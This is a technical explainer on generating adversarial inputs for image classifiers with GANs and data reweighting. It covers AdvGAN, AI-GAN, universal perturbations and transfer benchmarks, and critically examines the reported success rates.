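# Generating adversarial inputs with GANs and reweighting data to make a classifier err

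## Classifiers, adversarial examples, GANs and data weights

A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives an input one label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a photograph of a house number or the ground cover in a pixel of an aerial image. It can be right almost always on ordinary data and still fail on inputs that people find easy. To find such failures, a tester can alter inputs or make new ones until the classifier errs. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic data, are a common tool for making new inputs. A tester can also leave the inputs unchanged and use numerical weights to change how much each one counts. Giving hard cases more weight raises the classifier's error rate, just as including more of them in the test set would.

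### Scores, loss and access

For each input, a classifier computes one number per label, called a score, and predicts the label with the highest score. *SDM* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness, writes the scores for an image $x$ as $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, where $K$ is the number of labels, so the prediction is $\arg\max_k f_k(x)$. A standard step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A picture of a seven might get 0.90 for "7", 0.06 for "1" and a total of 0.04 for the other digits.

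The loss measures how badly such a prediction fits the correct label. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it is 0.11 if that probability is 0.90, 1.20 if it is 0.30, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the average loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The attacked classifier is the trained model under test. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the adversary can tamper with inputs after training but can't change the model or its training data.

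With white-box access, the tester knows the classifier's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise the loss and how fast. With black-box access, the tester sees only outputs, and the service may cap the number of queries. The US standards agency, NIST, also separates white-box from black-box attacks in its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) further divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which use the classifier's scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. The line between white-box and black-box attacks is less firm in practice, because an input that fools one network often fools another. A tester can therefore build attacks on their own network and then try them on a closed one.

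### Adversarial examples, with and without a pixel limit

An adversarial example is an input that the attacked classifier gets wrong although people would give it the correct label. The literature has no single definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted a very broad one, under which any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake qualifies. Most papers compare the input with an original, and they do so in different ways. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) sets out three criteria. Write $x$ for the original, $x'$ for the altered version, $f$ for the classifier's prediction and $c$ for the true label:

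- prediction change: $f(x') \neq f(x)$
- corrupted instance: $f(x') \neq c(x)$
- error region: $f(x') \neq c(x')$

The prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region criteria agree as long as the classifier was right at the start and the alteration leaves the true label unchanged. Suppose an attacker closes the loops of a handwritten 3 until it is an 8, and a perfect classifier outputs "8". This is a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance criteria, but under the error-region criterion the classifier has made no mistake. The error-region criterion matches the definition based on people's labels, and it requires a tester to establish label preservation, meaning that people still give the altered input its intended label.

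Attackers may want a classifier to give any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). If the attacker wants an image of a cat classified as a dog and the classifier outputs "fox", the targeted attack has failed, though the same output would count as a success in an untargeted attack.

The most studied adversarial examples come with a limit on the size of the change. For an untargeted attack on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, *SDM* states the task as

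$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon .$$

The goal is to find an image that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The change to the image is called a norm-bounded perturbation. The subscript $p$ sets how distance is measured. With $p = \infty$, $\epsilon$ limits the largest change in any pixel value; with $p = 2$, the square root of the summed squared changes; and with $p = 0$, the number of pixels that change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ under $p = \infty$ lets every pixel change by up to 0.1.

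The limit does a second job that is easy to overlook. If the change is small enough, researchers can assume that the original label still holds, and nobody has to look at the pictures. But real attackers seldom face such a limit. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the case of someone who replaces a stop sign with a purpose-made one, in another font or a smaller size. Drivers still read it as a stop sign, yet no bound on pixel changes covers it. They therefore defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any image $x$ for which

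$$o(x) \neq f(x), \qquad x \in \mathcal{O},$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to people and $o(x)$ is the label people give. Every norm-bounded adversarial example in their sense belongs to this larger set. The price of dropping the bound is that $o(x)$ is no longer known in advance. For their proposed contest, the organisers of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) accordingly required human judges to settle the true class of every image submitted.

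### Generative adversarial networks

A tester who wants new images of a class, and not altered copies of old ones, needs a model of what that class looks like. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed to learn one through a game between two networks. The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random numbers and turns it into data, such as an image $G(z)$. The space of these vectors is the latent space. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and returns a probability that it came from the real collection and not from $G$. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The game has the formula

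$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))] .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken over real images $x$ in the first term and over random vectors $z$ in the second. The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated images a probability near 0. Training alternates between changing $D$ to raise the sum and changing $G$ to lower it, with one step for each in the original experiments.

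For a fixed generator, the best discriminator returns $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and generated data. An image three times as common among the real data as among the generated data gets a score of 3/4. When the two distributions are identical, the best discriminator returns 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game reaches its optimum only when the distributions are identical, provided the networks can represent any function.

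GANs are hard to train in practice. Early on, generated images are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty. The second term of the GAN objective is then nearly flat, so $G$ gets almost no gradient to learn from. The generator may also settle on a few outputs that score well and produce little else. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes this failure, known as mode collapse. In a robustness test, mode collapse can make one weakness look like many, because the generator can produce a thousand images that the classifier gets wrong in essentially the same way.

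The formula contains no labels and no attacked classifier. To control what the picture shows, researchers use a conditional generator $g(z, y)$, which takes a label $y$ along with the random vector $z$. The requested $y$ serves as the image's intended label, though people may not agree with it.

### The Wasserstein GAN

The flat gradients come from the way the game measures the distance between real and generated data. When $D$ is optimal, the generator in effect reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. If the distributions do not overlap, this divergence has the same value however far apart they are. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaces it with the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance, which is the least work, counted as mass times distance moved, needed to reshape one distribution into the other. *From Approximation to Emergence*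 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives an example in which all the real data sit at 0 and all the generated data at $t$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for every $t$ other than 0, but the Wasserstein distance is $|t|$, which gives the generator a gradient to follow.

Nobody can try every way of moving the mass, but a theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, gives the same distance in another form:

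$$W(P_r, P_g) = \max_{\|f\|_L \leq 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_r}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_g}[f(x)] .$$

Here $P_r$ is the distribution of real data and $P_g$ that of generated data. The maximum is reached by the scoring function $f$ that puts the average score of real data as far as possible above that of generated data. The condition under the maximum requires $f$ to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that $|f(x) - f(y)| \leq \|x - y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$, so the scores of two points never differ by more than the distance between them. Without this limit, multiplying $f$ by ten would multiply the gap by ten, and there would be no maximum. In the two-point example with $t > 0$, the function $f(x) = -x$ reaches the maximum. It gives the real point a score of 0 and the generated point a score of $-t$, so the gap is $t$.

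A Wasserstein GAN lets a neural network $D$ play the part of $f$:

$$\min_G \; \max_{D \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] .$$

$D$ is trained to widen the gap in average score, and $G$ is trained to close it by producing data that score higher. Because $D$ now returns any real number instead of a probability, researchers call it a critic.

What remains is to keep the critic 1-Lipschitz. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each of its parameters to a narrow range, by default −0.01 to 0.01, and themselves called this "a clearly terrible way" to impose the condition. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, used the fact that a differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient never exceeds length 1, and added a gradient penalty. Their critic minimises

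$$\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\big] .$$

The first two terms are the gap with its sign reversed, because the critic is now minimising. The third measures how steep $D$ is at a point $\hat{x}$, chosen at random on the straight line between a real and a generated image, and penalises any departure from a steepness of 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty; Gulrajani and colleagues used 10 throughout. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, objected that the Lipschitz condition forbids only slopes above 1, and that even the best critic need not have slope 1 at a random $\hat{x}$. Their one-sided penalty, $(\max\{0, \|\nabla D(\hat{x})\| - 1\})^2$, applies only to slopes above 1.

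*Generating Natural Adversarial Hyperspectral examples with a modified Wasserstein GAN* (Burnel, Fatras and Courty, 2020) prints the one-sided penalty with a plus sign inside an expression that the critic maximises. Implemented as printed, this rewards steep slopes, so the term has to be subtracted instead. The first GAN formula in the paper by Song and colleagues has the same sign error, though their later critic loss is correct.

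The gradient penalty makes training more dependable. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random and trained each one both as a standard GAN and with the penalty. They counted a run as a success if its images passed a threshold on the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety. At a threshold of 5.0, 147 designs succeeded only with the penalty, 42 succeeded both ways, 11 failed both ways, and none succeeded only as a standard GAN. Mode collapse is more contested. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that it cannot occur if the critic reaches its optimum before each generator step, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* lists it among the problems that Lipschitz control does not remove. These positions are compatible because, in practice, the critic gets only a few training steps before each generator step and never quite reaches the optimum, so a tester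 still has to check the variety of the generator's output.

### The empirical distribution and importance weights

A tester has only $n$ collected examples, not the true distribution of inputs. The empirical distribution gives each of these examples probability $1/n$ and all other inputs probability zero. An ordinary test error is an average over this distribution, and an ordinary GAN learns to imitate it.

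Take five handwritten sevens. Four are plain, and the fifth has a crossbar, which leads the classifier to read it as a 2.

| Example | Probability on "7" | Loss | Correct? | Empirical weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 0.95 | 0.05 | yes | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| B, plain | 0.90 | 0.11 | yes | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| C, plain | 0.80 | 0.22 | yes | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| D, plain | 0.60 | 0.51 | yes | 0.20 | 0.125 |
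| E, crossed | 0.30 | 1.20 | no | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Under the empirical distribution, the error is 20% and the average loss is 0.42. Under the new weights, which also add up to 1, the error is 50% and the average loss is 0.71. The five pictures and the classifier are the same as before.

An importance weight is a number that makes an example count for more or less than $1/n$. It is usually used as a correction. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe its use when the available data and the data of interest follow different distributions. Each example is weighted by its density in the distribution of interest divided by its density in the distribution that supplied it. Suppose half the sevens in the place of use have a crossbar, but only a fifth of those in the sample do. The crossed seven then gets the ratio 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each plain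 one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying these by 1/5 gives the new weights in the table. If the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both places, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the loss in the place of use (*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, 2026). The estimate can still be imprecise, because one crossed seven now represents all crossed sevens. The five weighted examples are worth only 3.2 equally weighted ones, a figure known as the effective sample size.

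A robustness tester can also reverse the procedure and choose the weights based on the classifier's mistakes. Before training their GAN, Burnel and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one that gives example $i$ a probability $p_i$, which is larger where the classifier does badly. Weights chosen this way raise the error by design, so the higher error is informative only with a description of the population it would apply to.

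Weights change only how much existing points count, while a generator moves points or creates new ones. A weighted test set still contains real examples with their original labels, so there is no need to check whether they look natural. But weights can't create a new mistake. If the classifier had classified the crossed seven correctly, its error would have been zero under every weighting, although its average loss could still have risen. A generator can produce inputs that cause failures not found in the collected data, but each input needs a check of its realism and label. The outputs of a GAN trained on weighted data need the same check because they are also new points.

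### What counts as success

Without the pixel limit, a tester has to specify which inputs an attacker may use. Gilmer and colleagues list five possibilities. In the first two, the attacker receives an image and may change it either in ways nobody can detect or in any way that preserves its content. In the other three, the attacker has no assigned starting image and must supply something that looks like a real input, must supply something with a required content (any cat, for example), or may supply anything at all. Someone who illegally restreams a pay-per-view boxing match is an example of the second case, since viewers will tolerate cropping and thick borders as long as they can follow the fight.

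Papers define "unrestricted" adversarial inputs differently. Song and colleagues count only realistic images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) also counts unrealistic ones if their class is recognisable, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) was aimed at large, visible modifications. Because these rules differ, success rates measured under them are not comparable.

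Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for having people judge adversarial images, give the most exact definition of the term for altered images. It starts from an original $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier $f$ predicts. A transformation without a pixel-based norm limit turns $x$ into $x'$. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

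1. **Same human label.** The label that people most often give $x'$ is the one they most often give $x$.
2. **Wrong prediction.** $f(x')$ differs from that label.
3. **No noticeable modification.** People rate how modified an image looks, and the average ratings of altered and original images differ by at most a tolerance $\Delta$: $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]| \leq \Delta$, where $R_H$ is the rating. Fazlija and colleagues set $\Delta$ at 0.2.

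Without the requirement on the original, an attacker could claim success by returning unchanged an $x$ that the classifier already got wrong, or by moving the classifier from one defensible label for $x$ to another. The third condition compares the altered image with the source data rather than with an ideal photograph, so the image may be as grainy as the collection it came from.

The definition excludes images made from scratch because its first and third conditions require an original for comparison. The third could be adapted by comparing the average ratings of generated and real images. The first has no exact substitute, because a generated image has only an intended label, which people have to confirm. There is also no original that the classifier got right, so its errors on generated images have to be compared with its base error rate, the share of ordinary data it already gets wrong.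 A classifier that errs on 18% of real images of a class will err on about 18% of faithful generated ones without any attack.

Attack success rates also have different denominators. In one experiment, Song and colleagues took 1,000 generated images per digit, all of which the classifier got wrong, and reported the share that people labelled as the intended digit. Burnel and colleagues report the share of generated examples that the classifier gets wrong, without human labelling. An attack could score high on either measure and low on the other.

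### Routes to an error

The table lists the main methods, including one that uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps and allow outside guidance at each step. Sources sometimes differ on how much access to the classifier a method needs. Burnel and colleagues describe the latent-space search by Song and colleagues as needing only the classifier's outputs, but Song and colleagues assume full knowledge of the classifier.

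| Route | Access needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb an existing input | Gradients for the standard methods; outputs for query-based ones | Does a limited change to this input cause an error? |
| Search a trained generator's latent space | Gradients for a gradient-based search; outputs for trial and error | Does the classifier fail on some realistic new input of this class? |
| Reweight test data | Outputs on labelled test examples | How far does the error rise if the mix of existing cases shifts? |
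| Train a classifier on reweighted data | Control over the training weights | How badly can a classifier turn out when some training examples count for more? |
| Train a GAN on reweighted data | Outputs on labelled examples | Can a generator make new inputs like those the classifier already gets wrong? |
| Guide a diffusion model | Usually gradients, from the attacked classifier or a stand-in | Can steering the generation or editing of a realistic image lead to an error? |

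## Training a generator to perturb existing inputs

The usual way to perturb an image with white-box access is to compute the gradient of the loss for that one image and follow it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step and changes every pixel by the full allowance $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell_f(x, y)\big).$$

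Here $\ell_f(x, y)$ is the loss of the classifier $f$ on image $x$ with correct label $y$. Iterative methods take many small steps and bring the image back within the limit after each one. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD), which a tester can restart from several random points near $x$. All of these methods start over for each image. The alternative is to train a network once to output a perturbation for any image. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which trains such a network as part of a GAN.

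### How AdvGAN works

The generator $G$ receives an original image $x$, where an ordinary GAN would supply a random vector, and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same dimensions. The sum $x + G(x)$ then goes to two other networks. The discriminator $D$ scores how real it looks, and the attacked classifier $f$ supplies a loss for the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants. A third quantity measures the perturbation's size:

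$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x \, \ell_f(x + G(x), t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

The attack loss falls as the classifier becomes surer of the label $t$. The hinge loss is zero as long as the perturbation is no longer than $c$ and grows in proportion to the excess. With $c = 2$, a perturbation of length 1.5 costs nothing and one of length 2.5 costs 0.5. Training combines the three:

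$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} .$$

In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version of the GAN loss because it trains more stably. Their attack loss was the amount by which the highest score among the other labels exceeds the score of $t$, or zero if $t$ already scores highest. Once the loss is zero, making the classifier more confident in $t$ doesn't lower it further. The hinge penalises large perturbations without ruling them out, so they also capped the change to each pixel. The cap was 0.3 on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

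### Setting the weights

The generator can most easily fool the discriminator by outputting $G(x) = 0$, because the result is then a real image. If $\alpha$ is too high, training drifts toward this solution and the classifier still labels the images correctly. If $\alpha$ is too low, only the hinge loss constrains the perturbation, and it limits the perturbation's length, not its appearance.

A low $\beta$ lets perturbations grow well past $c$. If a tester then clips them to a pixel limit, the clipping may remove the part that fooled the classifier. A high $\beta$ makes $c$ a nearly strict limit. Perturbations no larger than $c$ aren't penalized, so a high $\beta$ doesn't force them to zero, but if $c$ is small, the generator may have too little room to change the prediction.

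Xiao and colleagues tested what each loss term contributes on MNIST. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% when they also replaced the hinge with a penalty on the perturbation's whole length. At their settings, the discriminator raised the success rate, although its purpose is to make the perturbed inputs look realistic.

Yu, Song and Lu found the same trade-offs in *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net* (2019), which uses a related design that generates both a base image and a perturbation for it. They put the adjustable weight on the attack loss and warn that raising it can lower image quality. Training could become quite unstable when they pushed the perturbations' average size too low, and tightening the size terms could also reduce attack success.

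### Access during training and afterwards

AdvGAN needs the classifier's gradients at every training step. After training, the generator perturbs each image in one forward pass, without access to the classifier. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox". It suits a tester who has full access to the classifier for a limited time, but the generator is fitted to that classifier, so its perturbations may stop working if the owner retrains the classifier.

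For a black-box classifier $b$, Xiao and colleagues first train a copy of it. In static distillation, the copy $f$ learns to reproduce $b$'s outputs on ordinary images that were not in $b$'s training data, and AdvGAN then attacks the copy. The weakness is that nothing makes the copy agree with $b$ on perturbed images. Dynamic distillation therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Train the generator and discriminator against the current copy.
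2. Send the newly perturbed images to $b$, and train the copy on $b$'s answers to them as well as to the originals.

| Attacked classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack success, static copy | Attack success, dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.0% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 99.2% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 99.1% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 92.4% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
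| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.0% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The copy used model C's architecture, which probably explains why even the static version did well against model C. A tester who doesn't know the architecture should expect results closer to those in the other rows. Xiao and colleagues claim that their black-box attack does not depend on adversarial examples transferring from one network to another. This seems too strong, because the generator learns only from the copy's gradients and its perturbations still have to work on $b$. Dynamic distillation makes this more likely by correcting the copy on the examples the generator currently produces, but it requires new queries in every round.

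### AdvGAN's results and the 92.76%

AdvGAN nearly always succeeded against undefended classifiers. Its semi-whitebox success rate was 99.3% on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet. On 100 ImageNet-style photographs, it reached 100% with a pixel limit of 0.01 and a random wrong label, out of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as the target. These rates are mainly of historical interest, because per-image gradient attacks also defeat undefended classifiers almost every time.

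Success rates were much lower against classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Xiao and colleagues trained each generator against an undefended classifier, then tested its images on defended versions. The images fooled the defended classifiers 5.6% to 18.7% of the time on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN did better than both FGSM and a slower optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons, and FGSM did best in the other, by 9.0% to 6.6%. None of the attacks took the defence into account, so the figures measure how well perturbations transfer to a defended classifier and are little evidence of how robust it is to an attacker with access to it.

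The abstract reports that AdvGAN "placed the first with 92.76% accuracy" on a public MNIST challenge. This figure, the paper's best known, is the accuracy of the defended classifier under attack. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST Challenge*, trained a robust network, kept its weights secret and invited researchers to submit perturbed versions of the 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. They ranked entries by the network's accuracy on them, so a lower number meant a better attack. The network misread 7.24% of AdvGAN's digits, including any it would have misread without an attack. The runner-up, PGD run against three adversarially trained copies of the network, left the network with 93.54% accuracy, a difference of 78 digits.

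In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, AdvGAN had white-box access to a public network from the same project and lowered its accuracy to 88.93%, while PGD lowered it to 93.66%. Much of that gap may come from a weak version of PGD. After Madry and colleagues released the secret network, a single 100-step run of PGD lowered its accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 random restarts lowered it almost three points further, to 89.62%. Later entries reached 88.00%, and Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs, reached 88.25%. AdvGAN's 88.93% can't be ranked exactly against these results because it was measured on the public network.

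### One generator for every target label

Each AdvGAN generator is trained for one target label, so targeting all ten digits requires ten generators. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the generator the target label as a second input. Its discriminator learns to classify perturbed images correctly as well as distinguish them from real ones. A separate attacker, trained jointly with the other networks, produces adversarial copies of real images, which the discriminator also learns to classify correctly. The generator is trained to fool both this more robust discriminator and the attacked classifier.

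The abstract of *AI-GAN* gives a success rate of "around 90%" on CIFAR-100; the measured average is 87.76%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 95.39% against a ResNet and 95.84% against a Wide ResNet. Bai and colleagues list AdvGAN at 99.30% against the ResNet and 94.70% against the Wide ResNet, but they appear to have swapped these numbers, since Xiao and colleagues report 99.3% for the Wide ResNet. In either order, AI-GAN has a higher success rate than AdvGAN on one network and a lower rate on the other.

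Against adversarially trained classifiers, AI-GAN had the highest rate in 7 of 12 comparisons, but its rates ranged only from 9.6% to 23.9%, and from 9.6% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10. During training, Bai and colleagues drew the target label at random from all the classes. If they did the same when testing, a classifier unaffected by the perturbation would still output the target about one time in ten, because the target would sometimes be the correct label. Rates near 10% could then mean that the attack had almost no effect.

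### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a classifier err on most images it is added to. Earlier methods found one pattern at a time, and repeated runs gave very similar ones. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues trained a generator to produce a distribution of these patterns. The generator turns a vector of ten random numbers into a pattern with values between −10 and 10, for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255.

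NAG has no discriminator, because there is no collection of true universal perturbations to train one on. The frozen classifier takes its place, and the generator minimises the sum of two losses. The fooling loss is $-\log(1 - q'_c)$, where $c$ is the label the classifier gave the clean image and $q'_c$ is the probability it gives that label after the perturbation. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1. The diversity loss is meant to guard against mode collapse. It is lower when two different perturbations, added to the same image, lead to different classifier outputs.

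Mopuri and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on 50,000. They measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes. This requires no true labels, but it also counts images that the classifier got wrong before the perturbation and right after it, so it can't be compared directly with an error rate. Averaged over 100 generated patterns, the fooling rate ranged from 77.6% to 96.4% across seven classifiers. The rates were lower on classifiers not used in training. On ResNet-152, the fooling rate rose from 61.5% with 1,000 training images to 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000.

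Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, use neither training images nor a generator network. They optimise one pattern $\delta$ directly. At each step they add the current pattern to random noise, crop regions from the result and enlarge them. They use these crops in place of photographs because a classifier detects traces of various objects in them. They then randomly rotate, scale or shuffle each crop, and adjust $\delta$ so that adding it to the crop strongly activates the classifier's internal layers.

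Some crops are harder to fool than others, so Lee and colleagues give crop $x_n$ the weight

$$w_n = \frac{1}{D_{KL}\big(P(x_n) \,\|\, Q(x_n)\big)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the classifier's output probabilities before and after adding $\delta$, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. A crop whose probabilities barely move gets a large weight. The weights guide only the search for the pattern; the classifier and the test images remain unweighted. In the printed loss, $w_n$ stands inside a logarithm, as $\log(w_n \|A\|)$ with $A$ the activations of a layer. Since this equals $\log w_n + \log \|A\|$, the weight no longer scales the activation term at all. To have the effect described, it must multiply the logarithm from outside.

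With changes to each pixel limited to 10/255, the method averaged a fooling rate of 89.95% on five classifiers, each attacked with a pattern made on it. In tests with ResNet-152, adding the weights improved the fooling rate on that network and on others. The main tests used convolutional networks, an older family of image classifiers, the earliest being AlexNet from 2012. These tests don't show how well the patterns work on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

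### Tests on transformers and newer defences

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred attacks under common settings. They prepared each attack on a ResNet-50, unless it required other networks, and tested it on other classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images and changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The table gives some of the success rates. The average covers eight standard classifiers, including the ResNet-50, and five defences. One of the defences, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification.

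| Attack | Type | Average | ViT (a transformer) | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | per image | 27.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| GRA | per image | 67.9% | 46.3% | 49.7% | 41.3% |
| DRA | per image, specially tuned source network | 86.4% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| GE-AdvGAN | generator | 52.2% | 18.1% | 41.2% | 45.3% |
| dSVA | generator | 58.5% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 46.9% |
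| LTP | generator | 75.1% | 53.5% | 41.1% | 26.0% |

LTP, which trains its generator to distort a network's internal features, beats the simple per-image attacks by a wide margin, but DRA, a per-image attack that first fine-tunes the source network, does better still. Against the adversarially trained network, all seven generation-based attacks in the comparison scored between 38% and 46%, while plain I-FGSM, the iterative form of FGSM, scored 39.7%. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, including errors the network makes without any attack. Since attacks of such different strength all score about 40%, those errors probably account for most of that 40%.

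Generators did better in an earlier test of dSVA. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained the dSVA generator on 1.28 million images to disrupt the features of two transformers trained without labels. They compared it with four per-image gradient attacks prepared on an ordinary ViT. On the convolutional network ResNet-50, dSVA's fooling rate was 81.7%, against 40.9% for the best gradient attack. Its rate was about one percentage point higher than the best gradient attack's on the transformers Swin and MaxViT, and less than one point lower on PiT.

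The large gain cannot be attributed to the generator alone, because dSVA also learned from different source networks than the gradient attacks did. Wu and colleagues include two older generators, CDA and BIA, trained on the same ViT as the gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, CDA reached 74.3%, but BIA reached only 21.8%, below every gradient attack. What the generator learns to disrupt therefore matters at least as much as whether the attack uses a generator or perturbs each image separately.

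dSVA also got past six older defended networks, with fooling rates from 52.5% to 89.1%. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, its 42.5% on an adversarially trained network was only 2.8 points above I-FGSM. The classifiers in both tests date from about 2022 or earlier, so neither test covers the newest vision models.

### When a trained generator is worth its cost

A generator saves time on each image but has to be trained first. If training takes time $T$ and the two methods need $t_{\text{grad}}$ and $t_{\text{gen}}$ per image, the generator saves time overall only when the number of images $n$ satisfies

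$$n > \frac{T}{t_{\text{grad}} - t_{\text{gen}}} .$$

Xiao and colleagues found that perturbing 1,000 images took less than 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and more than three hours with the optimisation attack. The AdvGAN figure excludes training. Bai and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for PGD. If training takes one hour, AdvGAN recovers that time after at most about 330 images compared with the optimisation attack, but only after about 5 million compared with PGD and 60 million compared with FGSM.

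Such estimates depend heavily on how the methods are timed. Yu and colleagues measured 13 milliseconds per MNIST image for their generator and 53 for FGSM, which would reduce the last figure to 90,000 images. Their FGSM time is almost 900 times that of Xiao and colleagues, perhaps because Yu's group processed images one at a time instead of in batches. Testers would get a more relevant estimate by timing both methods on their own equipment.

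For a white-box test on a few thousand images, PGD with many restarts is the better choice. It needs no training data and works on each image directly, whereas a generator has to apply what it learned from other images. A generator's low success rate is weak evidence that the classifier is robust, since the generator may have learned badly. A generator makes more sense when the tester has millions of images to perturb or will lose access to the classifier. It can also be worthwhile against a black-box classifier if a good source network is available. Xiao and colleagues suggest using AdvGAN to speed up adversarial training, but the classifier changes throughout that process, so the generator would have to be updated too.

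The variety of the output needs checking here too. *NAT* (2025) reports that earlier generators often produce the same pattern whatever the input. Its method trains separate generators to disrupt single neurons.

### Why a small change that passes the discriminator can still look wrong

The length of a perturbation is a poor measure of how it affects the picture. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Brightening each of them by 0.2 gives a perturbation of length $0.2 \times \sqrt{784} = 5.6$, which turns the background grey but leaves the digit readable. If closing the loops of a 3 takes ten white pixels, that perturbation has a length of only $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, but it turns the 3 into an 8. Limiting the change in each pixel to 0.3 would keep the added strokes faint, but it would still allow grey speckle across the whole background, which real MNIST digits do not have.

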